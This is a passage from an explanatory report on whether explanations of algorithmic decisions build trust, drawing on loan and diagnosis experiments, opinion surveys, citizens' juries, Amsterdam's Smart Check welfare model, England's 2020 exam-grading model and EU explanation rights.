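The pilot by Schoeffer and colleagues shows that agreement and trust do not always go together. Their model used gender as an input, which most participants considered the least appropriate factor and one called "ethically wrong". Yet people who received the most information gave the process the highest ratings. The ranking of factors they saw may have reassured them, because it put gender last. Yurrita and colleagues left gender out of Kim's application because the law protects it.

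Explanations can also shift blame onto the people affected by a decision. In the food experiment, the table made people more aware of how their own points had led to the result, and some decided that any unfairness was their own fault. That was reasonable where they had chosen the points. A bank's letter that lists only Ruth's debts and late payments might also lead her to blame herself, even if the fault was in the model.

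*The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024), the clearest test of biased systems, put participants in the loan officer's position. The researchers trained two models to predict whether borrowers would repay and deliberately biased both against women. One used gender directly, and the other used the borrower's university, which revealed gender when it was a women's college. Participants judged ten borrowers with the help of one of these models, and some also saw how much each input had influenced its prediction.

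Explanations helped people notice the model's bias when gender was listed, but not when only the university was listed. In both cases, people who saw explanations accepted more of the model's biased predictions. Even those who recognised the model was unfair didn't reliably correct for the bias.

Goyal and colleagues then told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them which universities were associated with which gender. In the university version, people who got both facts became more aware of the unfairness and made more favourable predictions about women. They had the kind of knowledge that Ben has about short leases. Ruth's letter doesn't contain that knowledge, and Anna would need it to see anything wrong with the letter.

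## Whether people need an explanation before they trust

Explanations often fail to win people over, but people might still refuse to trust a system that gives them none. Most people tell pollsters that AI decisions should always come with an explanation. They are less insistent when explanations would make the decisions less accurate. When a researcher offered people free explanations of a lending model's predictions, about half didn't look at them.

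### What people tell pollsters

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,513 UK residents. The researchers told participants that it may not always be possible to explain how an AI system made a decision, then asked how they would weigh explanation against accuracy. Only 8% put accuracy first, while 62% thought a decision should always come with an explanation.

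However, that 62% includes 37% who thought humans, not computers, should always make such decisions and be able to explain them. Only about 25% would let a computer decide as long as it always gave an explanation. *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports 31% and 22% for these groups in the survey's first wave. Another 26% wanted explanations only in some circumstances.

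Part of the apparent demand for explanations therefore seems to be a demand for a human decision-maker. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* supports this. It reports that fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision on matters such as loans, hiring or parole without human supervision. Between 45% and 54% want no AI in those decisions at all, so a better explanation wouldn't satisfy them.

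People can also favour a use of AI while worrying that they can't see how it works. In the 2025 survey, 54% were concerned about transparency when AI assesses loan applicants, but overall people saw more benefit than cause for concern in that use. Asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 72% chose laws and regulations, 65% chose appeals procedures, and 61% chose information about how AI systems had made decisions about them.

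### What they would give up for accuracy

People can consider an explanation important and still be willing to do without one. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, tested both how much people value explanations and whether they insist on them, in seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the UK.

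In the first study, 170 people rated how important it was that AI be explainable in twenty uses, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 4 out of 5, with 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not clearly differ between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised. Average ratings from representative samples in the two countries were 3.70 and 3.68. In later studies, people cared more about explanations when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce. They cared only slightly less about explanations when the AI was right 90% of the time than when it was right 60%.

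Nussberger and colleagues then asked people to trade accuracy against explainability on a slider. One end stood for an AI system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable, and the other for one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. In both studies that used the slider, with 112 and 1,344 participants, the average answer was closer to the accuracy end. People were most willing to give up explainability for accuracy when stakes were high or resources scarce, which were also the cases where they valued explanations most.

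But the preference for accuracy was modest. The published statistics imply that the average answer was about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 40% of them favoured explanation. In the larger study, the effects of stakes and scarcity were tiny. The slider also made explanation look unattractive, since a system that is never accurate is useless however clearly it explains itself. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which mentioned mistakes, may have biased people towards choosing accuracy.

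Members of two citizens' juries had much longer to consider the same choice. In February 2019, as van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days questioning experts and discussing four uses of AI. For each use, they voted for one of three systems:

| Votes out of 36 | Diagnosing strokes | Matching kidneys to patients | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
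|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, less accurate than human experts | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, more accurate than experts | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the kidney case, 13 jurors said it was at least fairly important for the individual to get an explanation, but only three voted for a system that would give one. At least ten jurors therefore voted for a system without explanations, even though they considered them important.

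The jurors' reasons suggest this willingness depends on the outcome. They felt a kidney patient mainly needs to know that a match has been found. One compared a match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came out, but that reasoning suits good news. In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors wanted explanations so that people could improve their prospects, perhaps because the jurors were picturing someone the system had turned down. Ruth has more in common with a rejected job applicant than with a patient offered a kidney.

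The jury organisers' choice of speakers may have contributed to the contrast between the health cases and the others. In the health cases, jurors heard from people close to the patients' side, including someone waiting for a kidney. In the others, they heard from people who would use the systems, such as recruitment staff. McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, reinterprets the juries' findings as ambivalence. This fits the recruitment case well, since the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems and 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. It fits the lopsided health votes less well.

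The jurors were much more willing than the survey respondents to give up explanations. They knew how much accuracy they would gain, and none of their three options was a human decision-maker. In practice, they might not have had to choose between accuracy and explanations. Van der Veer and colleagues note that simple models sometimes predict about as well as complex ones. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate.

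### Who looks at an explanation

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied what people do when they can have an explanation for free. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and decided how to allocate real loans of $10,000. They saw two unemployed borrowers. An AI system had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. Some participants got a fixed bonus of $0.50, while others got $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

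Chan's registration of the study, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025), lists a planned sample of 2,500 participants and three versions of the explanation. The first was a vague account of how such models work. The second added SHAP values for the borrower's finances, and the third also included SHAP values for race and gender.

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. A summary also called *Preference for explainable AI*, from the research library Altiorem, reports that participants whose bonus depended on repayment were 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to avoid explanations. Those two figures imply that about 45% declined an explanation when their bonus was fixed and about 54% when it depended on repayment. The two accounts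 differ slightly, but in both, roughly half the participants declined.

Some of those participants seem to have been avoiding bad news about the model. A bonus tied to repayment made people more eager to see predictions and less eager to see explanations, especially if they knew that an explanation might mention race and gender. When Chan replaced those details with arbitrary ones, the difference between the two bonus schemes almost vanished. People had reason to expect an uncomfortable choice, because those who learned that the model had counted race and gender against a borrower were 7.4 points more likely to shift towards treating both borrowers equally. Other participants, given the chance to cut the earnings of someone who had accepted a biased recommendation, imposed penalties 51% higher if that person had chosen not to find out about the bias.

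People also misjudged how useful an explanation would be. In a second experiment, they said how much they would pay to learn whether an AI system had labelled a loan "high risk" because of a two-year employment gap. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably wrong. But the amount people would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning, in which case it increased by 23.7%.

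These results count against the idea that people insist on an explanation before they use a system's output. Even participants with a fixed bonus, who had no money to lose by looking at an explanation, often didn't. But declining an explanation doesn't prove trust, since some participants may not have cared much about a stranger's loan or may have wanted to finish quickly. There is also evidence that a lack of explanation can put people off. Nussberger and colleagues cite an experiment in which people avoided relying on an AI system that recommended jokes if it seemed opaque to them, even when they knew it outperformed humans.

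Chan's participants were users. Ruth would certainly read an explanation of why she was refused, but she might have to get it from a loan officer who had a financial reason not to look at it.

### Whether accuracy is enough

The best-known argument that it can be wise to trust a system without an explanation comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who in 2019 compared opaque AI systems to medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises moods. London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. Choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. London writes that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice" unless other benefits make up for that risk.

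Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard quote that line in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022) and reverse it. They argue that accurate outputs don't make anyone healthier unless doctors use them well. If doctors refuse to use systems they can't interpret, a less accurate one that they do use may help more patients, and insisting on the accurate one could be the lethal prejudice. Doctors do seem to prefer systems they can interpret. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, though nobody asked them how much accuracy they would give up for it.

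The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because drug trials count the patients who get better, while tests of an AI system usually count its correct outputs. The case for trusting an opaque system would be much stronger if it had been tested like a drug, with doctors using it on real patients.

Buijsman extends the argument beyond medicine and maintains that people who care only about outcomes should still want explanations. In one experiment that Buijsman cites, people working alone correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine 55.5% of the time. With help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time, they managed only 53.9%, because they mostly kept their own answer when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI system's help. Those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently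 because they put in less effort.

It is less clear that explanations would solve these problems. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference to people's decisions in most experiments. But people who saw them were also no better at predicting what the system would do, so Buijsman concludes that these methods fail to produce understanding and that the experiments reveal little about what understanding could achieve. The prediction test lets researchers check whether people understand the system separately from whether their decisions change, so this defence doesn't depend on counting only successful explanations as real ones. Buijsman also cites a few experiments in which explanations designed for the task made people less likely to follow bad advice.

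An experiment by Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) complicates the argument. They had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with an AI system that was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the system was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The overall effect was therefore

$$0.73 \times 6.3 - 0.27 \times 4.9 \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

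Explanations improved the results on average, but they made the students worse at catching the system's mistakes, which is the main purpose of human oversight. If the system had been right less than about 44% of the time, the same two effects would have made the results worse overall.

Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better decisions despite these difficulties, there is no reason based on outcomes to prefer a less accurate system that people can explain.

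### Challenging a decision

Buijsman's case is stronger for correcting mistakes after a decision. The information Ruth needs depends on her objection. If she thinks the bank has the wrong figure for her income, she only needs to see the data it used. If she suspects the bank discriminates, figures on how it treats thousands of applicants would be more useful than her own letter. The philosopher Krishnan similarly defends opaque systems by arguing that people can detect bias from the pattern of outcomes.

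But Ruth's complaint is that the bank drew the wrong conclusion from correct data, because it didn't know about her month in hospital. Buijsman sees no good alternative to an explanation when someone objects to the reasoning behind a decision.

Organisations also need to find out why their systems go wrong. When Tesla's driving software mistook a full moon for an orange traffic light, the similar colour and shape made the cause fairly obvious. Subtler mistakes lack such clues. Buijsman admits, though, that knowing the cause may not help much, because engineers often have few ways to fix a model besides retraining it.

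Buijsman reviews arguments by other philosophers that people deserve explanations even if these never change an outcome. Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent one's own interests, which includes planning how to meet the rules and holding someone to account for misapplying them. Vaassen argues that people who don't know how decisions about them are made lose some of their autonomy, because they can't shape their lives around their own goals. Lazar argues that AI systems give some people power over others, and that this power isn't legitimate, however good the results, if those subject to it can't find out how it works.

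One reply is that people could get much of this from general information about a system, such as its purpose, its error rates and how well its appeals work. With that information, Ruth could object to the bank's model as a whole or decide to borrow elsewhere. Buijsman, who helped develop this reply in earlier work, now thinks it is incomplete, because a generally acceptable system can still treat one person wrongly.

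### When trust has to come first

All these arguments assume that someone can give the explanation. In the model by Truong and colleagues, that isn't always possible, and trust then takes the place of an explanation instead of resulting from one.

The model also implies that explaining can become harder as the explainer learns more. If an expert's knowledge grows from 100 concepts to 400 but the listener still shares only four of them, the average number of attempts rises from 20 to 80. Suppose the effort of each attempt equals 2% of the value of a successful explanation. Then 20 attempts take effort equal to 40% of that value and 80 attempts take 160%, so only the shorter search is worth starting. An AI system that knew far more than its users might face the longer search, unless it was also better at guessing what they knew.

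Truong and colleagues consider trust a worse basis for accepting a conclusion than an explanation, because people who accept a conclusion on trust can't adapt it to new circumstances or pass on the reasons for it. They also warn that people might come to trust a language model because of its facile explanations, and then ask it for fewer real ones. In that case, explanations would come before trust, as in the usual account, but the trust would be undeserved.

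### Three meanings of "necessary"

Explanation doesn't seem to be *psychologically* necessary for trust. Large majorities of jurors chose unexplained systems for health care, many of Chan's participants ignored free explanations, and other studies found only a weak link between explainability and trust. Some people may refuse to trust anything unexplained, and a larger number want a human to decide, which is a different demand. The main gap in the evidence concerns people who have just lost something because of a decision. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would give rejected applicants either an explanation or proof of the system's accuracy and compare how many willingly accepted the decision.

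A survey can't settle whether people are morally owed an explanation. The 62% in the UK survey reflects what people believe they should get, and many of the jurors thought differently once they had heard about particular cases. The arguments from autonomy and legitimacy seem most persuasive when the decision-maker has power over someone whose interests conflict with its own. That is true of Ruth's bank, but not of a stroke patient's doctor, who wants the same thing as the patient. If the bank owes Ruth an explanation for that reason, it owes her one whether or not the explanation makes her trust the bank.

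The best-supported claim is that, in practice, people need an explanation to challenge a decision on some grounds but not others. They can correct wrong data and uncover discrimination by other means, and explanations can make errors harder to notice, as they did for the medical students. The support comes more from argument than from experiments, since researchers have rarely asked people to write a real appeal with and without an explanation. Still, Ruth would probably need one. If the bank had told her only that its model was accurate, she wouldn't know that the late payments had counted against her, and she would have little reason to mention the hospital.

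## Explained systems in real use

Hardly anyone in the experiments stood to lose anything, whereas people who apply for welfare or wait for exam results can lose a lot. Organisations have used a few carefully explained systems on such people, but without a comparison group that got no explanation, so nobody knows how people would have reacted without one. The well-known cases are also mostly failures, because reporters seldom write about a system that everyone quietly accepts. These cases can refute the idea that a good explanation always persuades people, but they can't show how often it does.

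The most fully documented case is Smart Check, a model Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city explained the model at length to a council representing welfare recipients, and the council asked the city to stop the project.

### A welfare model that people could read

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home without warning. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the main article from a joint reporting project by three news organisations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first reading. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find mistakes in a larger share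 of those investigations, and keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

The city chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that people can read directly. In its basic form, it works out a score like this:

$$\text{score} = g\big(b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_{15}(x_{15})\big)$$

Each $x$ is one fact about the applicant, and each $f$ is a curve the model has learned for that fact. The model adds the values from the 15 curves to a starting value $b$, and $g$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. Anyone can look at the curve for assets and see how much a given amount of savings adds to the score. The model consists of these contributions, so there is little room for an unfaithful explanation, whereas SHAP and LIME have to work out contributions afterwards.

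The 15 inputs included the applicant's total assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid stand-ins for ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, and the city set the cutoff at 0.56.

Amsterdam was also unusually open with outsiders. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city gave reporters its code and documents at once, after they had fought for over a year to get similar material elsewhere. The reporters chose Amsterdam partly because it had tried so hard to do everything right. If explanation were enough to win acceptance, Amsterdam should have been one of the easier places to see it.

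### The Participation Council says no

In autumn 2021, city staff first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and other representatives. According to the city's own account on Openresearch Amsterdam, they covered the model's purpose, its data and inputs, the tests for bias and the effect on caseworkers' jobs, and then answered questions. Two more meetings followed, and in March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop.

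It gave three main reasons. It thought counting an applicant's year of birth as a risk factor was discriminatory. It objected to the city using people's data in this way without transparency or democratic control. It also considered the exercise disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The last objection is that, for every 1,000 applications, Smart Check would process the personal data of all 1,000 applicants to help find the roughly 30 applications that were fraudulent. The city could reply that caseworkers already read every application, and that it was looking for honest mistakes as well as fraud. Both sides could understand the model, accept every number, and still disagree about whether the search was worth the intrusion.

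The city removed age and some other inputs and continued the project. Its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. On its research platform, the city later described the Council's contribution as "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm, although the Council had advised abandoning it.

### Testing, the pilot and the end

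In May 2022 the city's analysts found that the model was biased against migrants. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, and was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city counted these differences as bias because its standard was that each group should bear an equal share of wrongful investigations. By another standard the model was biased against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often mistaken.

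The analysts also checked the caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the analysts changed how much each past case counted in its training. Where investigators had found a problem, they gave the case less weight if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases without a problem. This weakened the link the model had learned between non-Western applicants and mistakes. The gap between nationalities nearly vanished, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

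In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The city and the journalists give different accounts of what happened:

| | Openresearch Amsterdam | Lighthouse Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of the pilot | April to August | June to August |
| Finding applications worth investigating | Appeared better than the old method | Barely different from the old method |
| People flagged | Fewer wrongly flagged | More investigations, too many people wrongly flagged |
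| Bias | Inconclusive | Against women and Dutch nationals |

If the model flagged more people and was right about as often as before, it must have wrongly flagged more people. The city's claim could still be true if the city meant the share of flags that were wrong, which might have fallen slightly. The journalists' version seems more reliable, because they published their code and the city itself ran their tests on its data. When the city reran parts of its own analysis, it got somewhat different results and couldn't fully explain why.

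The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, the difference would be 22%, but chance alone could produce it. Even if the model had wrongly flagged 80 of each, the true rates could have differed by almost three percentage points. The alderman in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, wanted certainty that the model did not discriminate, and a pilot of that size couldn't have provided it. He ended the pilot in November 2023, and the elected city council agreed the following April.

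Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had documented. The public explanation of Smart Check remained online. Its entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, was last changed in September 2025. The entry lists the model as out of use but still describes it as fairer than the old method on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases. A resident who relied on it would understand what data the model used but have the wrong idea of how well it worked.

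### Whether the Council misunderstood

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole Council would ever have supported Smart Check. He told the reporters that there was "too much emotion in that group" and that its members feared another scandal. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, partly supported his view when she said, "We distrusted it from the start."

De Koning joined the project after the Council had given its advice and the analysts had then corrected the model, so he may not have seen the discussions himself. A person can also distrust a plan from the start and still have good objections to it. The Council's complaint about year of birth was specific enough for the city to act on. Its fear of discrimination also turned out to be reasonable, although the groups that fared worst in the pilot were not the ones people had worried about most.

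Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate with much more technical knowledge, came to the same conclusion. He had advised the city on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check. In November 2023 he recommended ending it, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it was useful enough to justify the risk. Deloitte and the data protection officer, who also knew the project well, had approved it. Well-informed people therefore disagreed about the project, and a poor explanation is unlikely to be the reason.

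Disappointment with an outcome can't explain the Council's advice either, since Smart Check hadn't yet flagged anyone when the Council gave it. Council members were judging a policy, so we can learn little from the case about how an applicant would respond to an explanation of her own score. Van der Vliet said that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" They couldn't have learned that from a list of inputs, and the city didn't know either until it had run the pilot.

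Explaining Smart Check may also have increased opposition to it. The Council could object to the use of year of birth only because the city had disclosed it, much as Ruth learned from her letter that her address counted. But secrecy might have made the Council even more hostile, and there is no comparable case to test this against.

As with Ben, it would have helped to ask the Council in advance what would change its mind. If the Council had named a condition, such as a pilot with no consequences for applicants, the city could have tried to meet it. If it had said that no model should ever score welfare applicants, further presentations would have wasted everyone's time.

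### Past scandals as evidence

The Council had reasons for distrust that long predated Smart Check. In 1984, a Dutch welfare office cut off the benefits of Albine Grumböck, a single mother, after a neighbour who worked there secretly watched her home and recorded visits from a male friend. She won in court, but investigators kept wide powers. Amsterdam had also used an earlier model, the Fraud Scorecard, which counted gender, education and neighbourhood as risk factors.

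The worst scandal came to light in 2019, the year work on Smart Check began. The national government had used an algorithm to look for child care benefit fraud and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Some of the parents fell into poverty. The government resigned in 2021, the year Amsterdam presented its plan to the Council.

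A simple calculation shows how far such a history can outweigh a good explanation. Suppose a Council member knows of two earlier systems, both of them unfair, and has no other information. If she starts out as open-minded as the people in Aumann's coin example, who considered every degree of bias equally likely, her chance that the next system is fair should be

$$\frac{0+1}{2+2} = 0.25$$

If the city's explanation is twice as likely to come from a fair system as from an unfair one, her odds that the system is fair rise from 1:3 to 2:3, a probability of 0.40. She has taken the explanation seriously, but she would still vote against the system.

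Her starting figure might be too pessimistic, because she has probably heard about the systems that caused scandals and not about those that worked well. Judging explanation by famous cases has the same problem. To correct her impression, the city would need to give her evidence about other systems, since explaining how Smart Check worked could not correct it.

Marc van Hoof, a lawyer who has represented welfare recipients for decades, told the reporters that the government and the people don't trust each other. The city's spokesperson partly agreed, blaming a national system that "creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish". Explaining Smart Check meant explaining how the city decided whom to suspect, so it was bound to remind people of this distrust.

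### Staff who overruled the model they understood

Distrust of an institution can't explain every rejection. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) studied employees of Tapestry, which owns the fashion brands Coach and Kate Spade. They decided how many of each product to send to each shop, and could follow or overrule a model's recommendation. They had no obvious reason to distrust the organisation behind the model, because they worked for it.

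In the experiment Brown describes in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, staff made half of these decisions with a simple model and half with a complex one. The simple model took a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. The complex one applied machine learning to 16 weeks of sales and data on promotions and holidays. When staff felt very uncertain about what would sell, they accepted more recommendations from the complex model, although they couldn't follow how it produced them.

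To see why, suppose a shop sold 4, 8 and 12 handbags in the last three weeks, and the simple model gives those weeks weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. It recommends sending

$$0.2 \times 4 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 12 = 9.2$$

or about nine bags. An employee can see that last week's sales account for most of this. If she thinks a local festival caused them, she may send only five. The complex model also recommends nine, but it gives her nothing in particular to argue with.

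DeStefano and colleagues interviewed 14 people at the company, ten of whom made these decisions, and concluded that staff often overestimated how well they understood the causes of sales. They call this *overconfident troubleshooting*. Staff made up stories connecting the simple model's inputs to its recommendation, then overruled it because of them. As a result, shops ran out of stock more often and sold less. Prior beliefs affected these decisions without any hostility from staff, because being able to follow the model let them apply those beliefs to its recommendations.

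The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to understand a model, though. Staff knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, which DeStefano et al. think made staff more willing to accept it. The models also used different data. Staff who knew that the simple one ignored holidays had a sensible reason to adjust its figures, even if they adjusted them badly. A cleaner test would have given staff the same model's recommendations with and without an explanation.

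At Zara, another fashion company, managers could overrule a system that recommended prices for sales. IESE Insight reports that when Zara gave them clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, they followed the recommendations more, especially those who had overruled them most. This feedback on results gave managers evidence that their own judgement was costing money, whereas the simple model at Tapestry only showed staff how it had arrived at a number.

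### A published formula for exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic closed British schools, and governments replaced the summer exams with calculated grades. In England, the exam regulator Ofqual oversaw the method. It was a statistical model, not advanced AI, but millions of people had an opinion on it.

Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked all the students in each subject. The model then calculated how many of each grade the school would get from its past results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. It assigned these grades in order of rank. Cuthbert (2020) explains in *A-Levels 2020* that if a school had more than 15 students in a subject, the grades their teachers had proposed were not used.

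Suppose a school has 20 history students, and its teachers think five deserve an A. If the school's past results entitle it to only two, the student ranked third gets a B. An explanation of her grade could be short, complete and faithful: "You came third, and your school had two As." She could understand every word and still be furious. Cuthbert's complaint was that the method judged students on the merits of earlier students at the same school.

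Ofqual didn't publish the full method beforehand. When a parliamentary committee asked for it, Ofqual's head admitted that schools could have used it to work out their students' grades early. Ofqual gave an outline in July and published the details in a 319-page report on results day in August, according to FE News' *Awarding GCSE, AS & A levels in summer 2020*. This gave critics more to object to. In the Science Media Centre's *expert comments on the Ofqual interim report*, George Constantinides of Imperial College London argued that the model's adjustment for earlier results would penalise schools that were good at narrowing gaps.

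After a public outcry, the government dropped the calculated grades and students got the grades their schools had submitted. Ofqual later acknowledged to a House of Commons committee that the fairness it had achieved "was not felt to be acceptable". The Ada Lovelace Institute traced the problem to the model's goal, which put maintaining standards across schools ahead of accuracy for individual students. Ofqual had explained how it pursued this goal, but many families didn't share that goal.

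Outcome favourability must account for some of the anger, since thousands of students lost university places they had counted on.

 It can't account for all of it. Cuthbert was writing before results day, when no student in England knew who had lost.

People also disagreed about the facts. Many believed that the grades had put poorer students at a disadvantage, and *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the UK's statistics watchdog, the Office for Statistics Regulation, calls that belief a key cause of the dissatisfaction. Yet the regulators' analyses had found that gaps between groups did not widen. The belief and the analyses could both be right in a sense, since a gap can stay the same and still be unfair. The review adds that there had been little public discussion of these patterns before results day, so we can't tell from this case whether people would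 have rejected the evidence had they seen it in time.

The right to appeal is another complication. At first, schools in England could appeal only if someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative error, so a student couldn't argue that she deserved a better grade. Ofqual's *further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) concluded that an appeal process after results had been essential for students whose grades the model might get badly wrong. Scotland had promised free appeals that would consider evidence about the grades themselves, but its results also caused an immediate outcry, so promising appeals evidently wasn't enough either, at least when a quarter of all grades had just been lowered.

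The four UK nations used somewhat different models and all abandoned them, which makes it less likely that one badly written explanation was to blame. But the models had a lot in common, including late publication and a heavy reliance on schools' past results, and no nation tried explaining its model early and in full.

In ordinary years, examiners use statistics and expert judgement to decide how many marks earn each grade. The watchdog observes that most people may not understand how this works but have confidence in it because it is well established. If so, families had accepted a process they didn't understand for years, then rejected one whose details anyone could look up.

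### Trusting whoever built it

People can also trust a system because of who made it. In one study, residents in Vienna trusted a carbon-footprint tool because researchers had built it. Atf and Lewis attribute the study to Cech and Wagner, who designed the tool with people in the Aspern Seestadt district.

This is a much easier case than Amsterdam's. The tool told people about their own emissions and couldn't cut off anyone's income, so errors in its calculations would have done little harm. The residents had also helped create it, which may have raised their trust by itself. Researchers asked for their opinions of the tool, so some residents may have answered favorably out of politeness.

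*Humans, AI, and Context* (2023) found a similar pattern among users of a bird identification app. Users believed in the app's integrity because the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for bird science, had developed it. They judged its ability by its popularity and their own experience with it. Their confidence seems justified, since one of the developers had put its accuracy at about 90% for good photographs.

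Reputation therefore helped these two tools and hurt Smart Check. The comparison is rough because the stakes were so different, and a good reputation can also win trust for a bad system. But a birdwatcher can test the app on a robin, while a welfare applicant in Amsterdam would have encountered Smart Check perhaps once and had to judge it mostly by what she knew of the welfare office.

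## What follows for explainability requirements

The European and American rules require only that organisations give people reasons, whether or not those reasons persuade anyone. Amsterdam could not have complied with a law that required it to make applicants agree with Smart Check, because no explanation of the model could have changed what people already knew about the welfare office.

### What the law requires

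Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If Ruth's bank applied its 75% cutoff without any real human involvement, she could use these rights.

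The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) explains what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, so the explanation she received was for a result that contradicted the decision.

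An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a year of other people's scores so that she could check it. The Court of Justice held instead that CK was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as Ruth's counterfactual does.

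The Court also said that the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. If a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision than the GDPR right does. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation decides "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk AI system. Credit scoring is listed as a high-risk use, so Article 86 can apply even when a loan officer makes the final decision. The affected person can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Act's preamble, in the copy published by Springlex (2024), describes the explanation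 as "a basis on which the affected persons are able to exercise their rights". Like the GDPR right, it is meant to support a challenge. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and according to a commentary from AlgoSoc, it is likely to have limited practical effect beside the GDPR.

Most of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation published that July postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports. For uses such as credit scoring, these rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 wasn't postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system were, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on the article before then.

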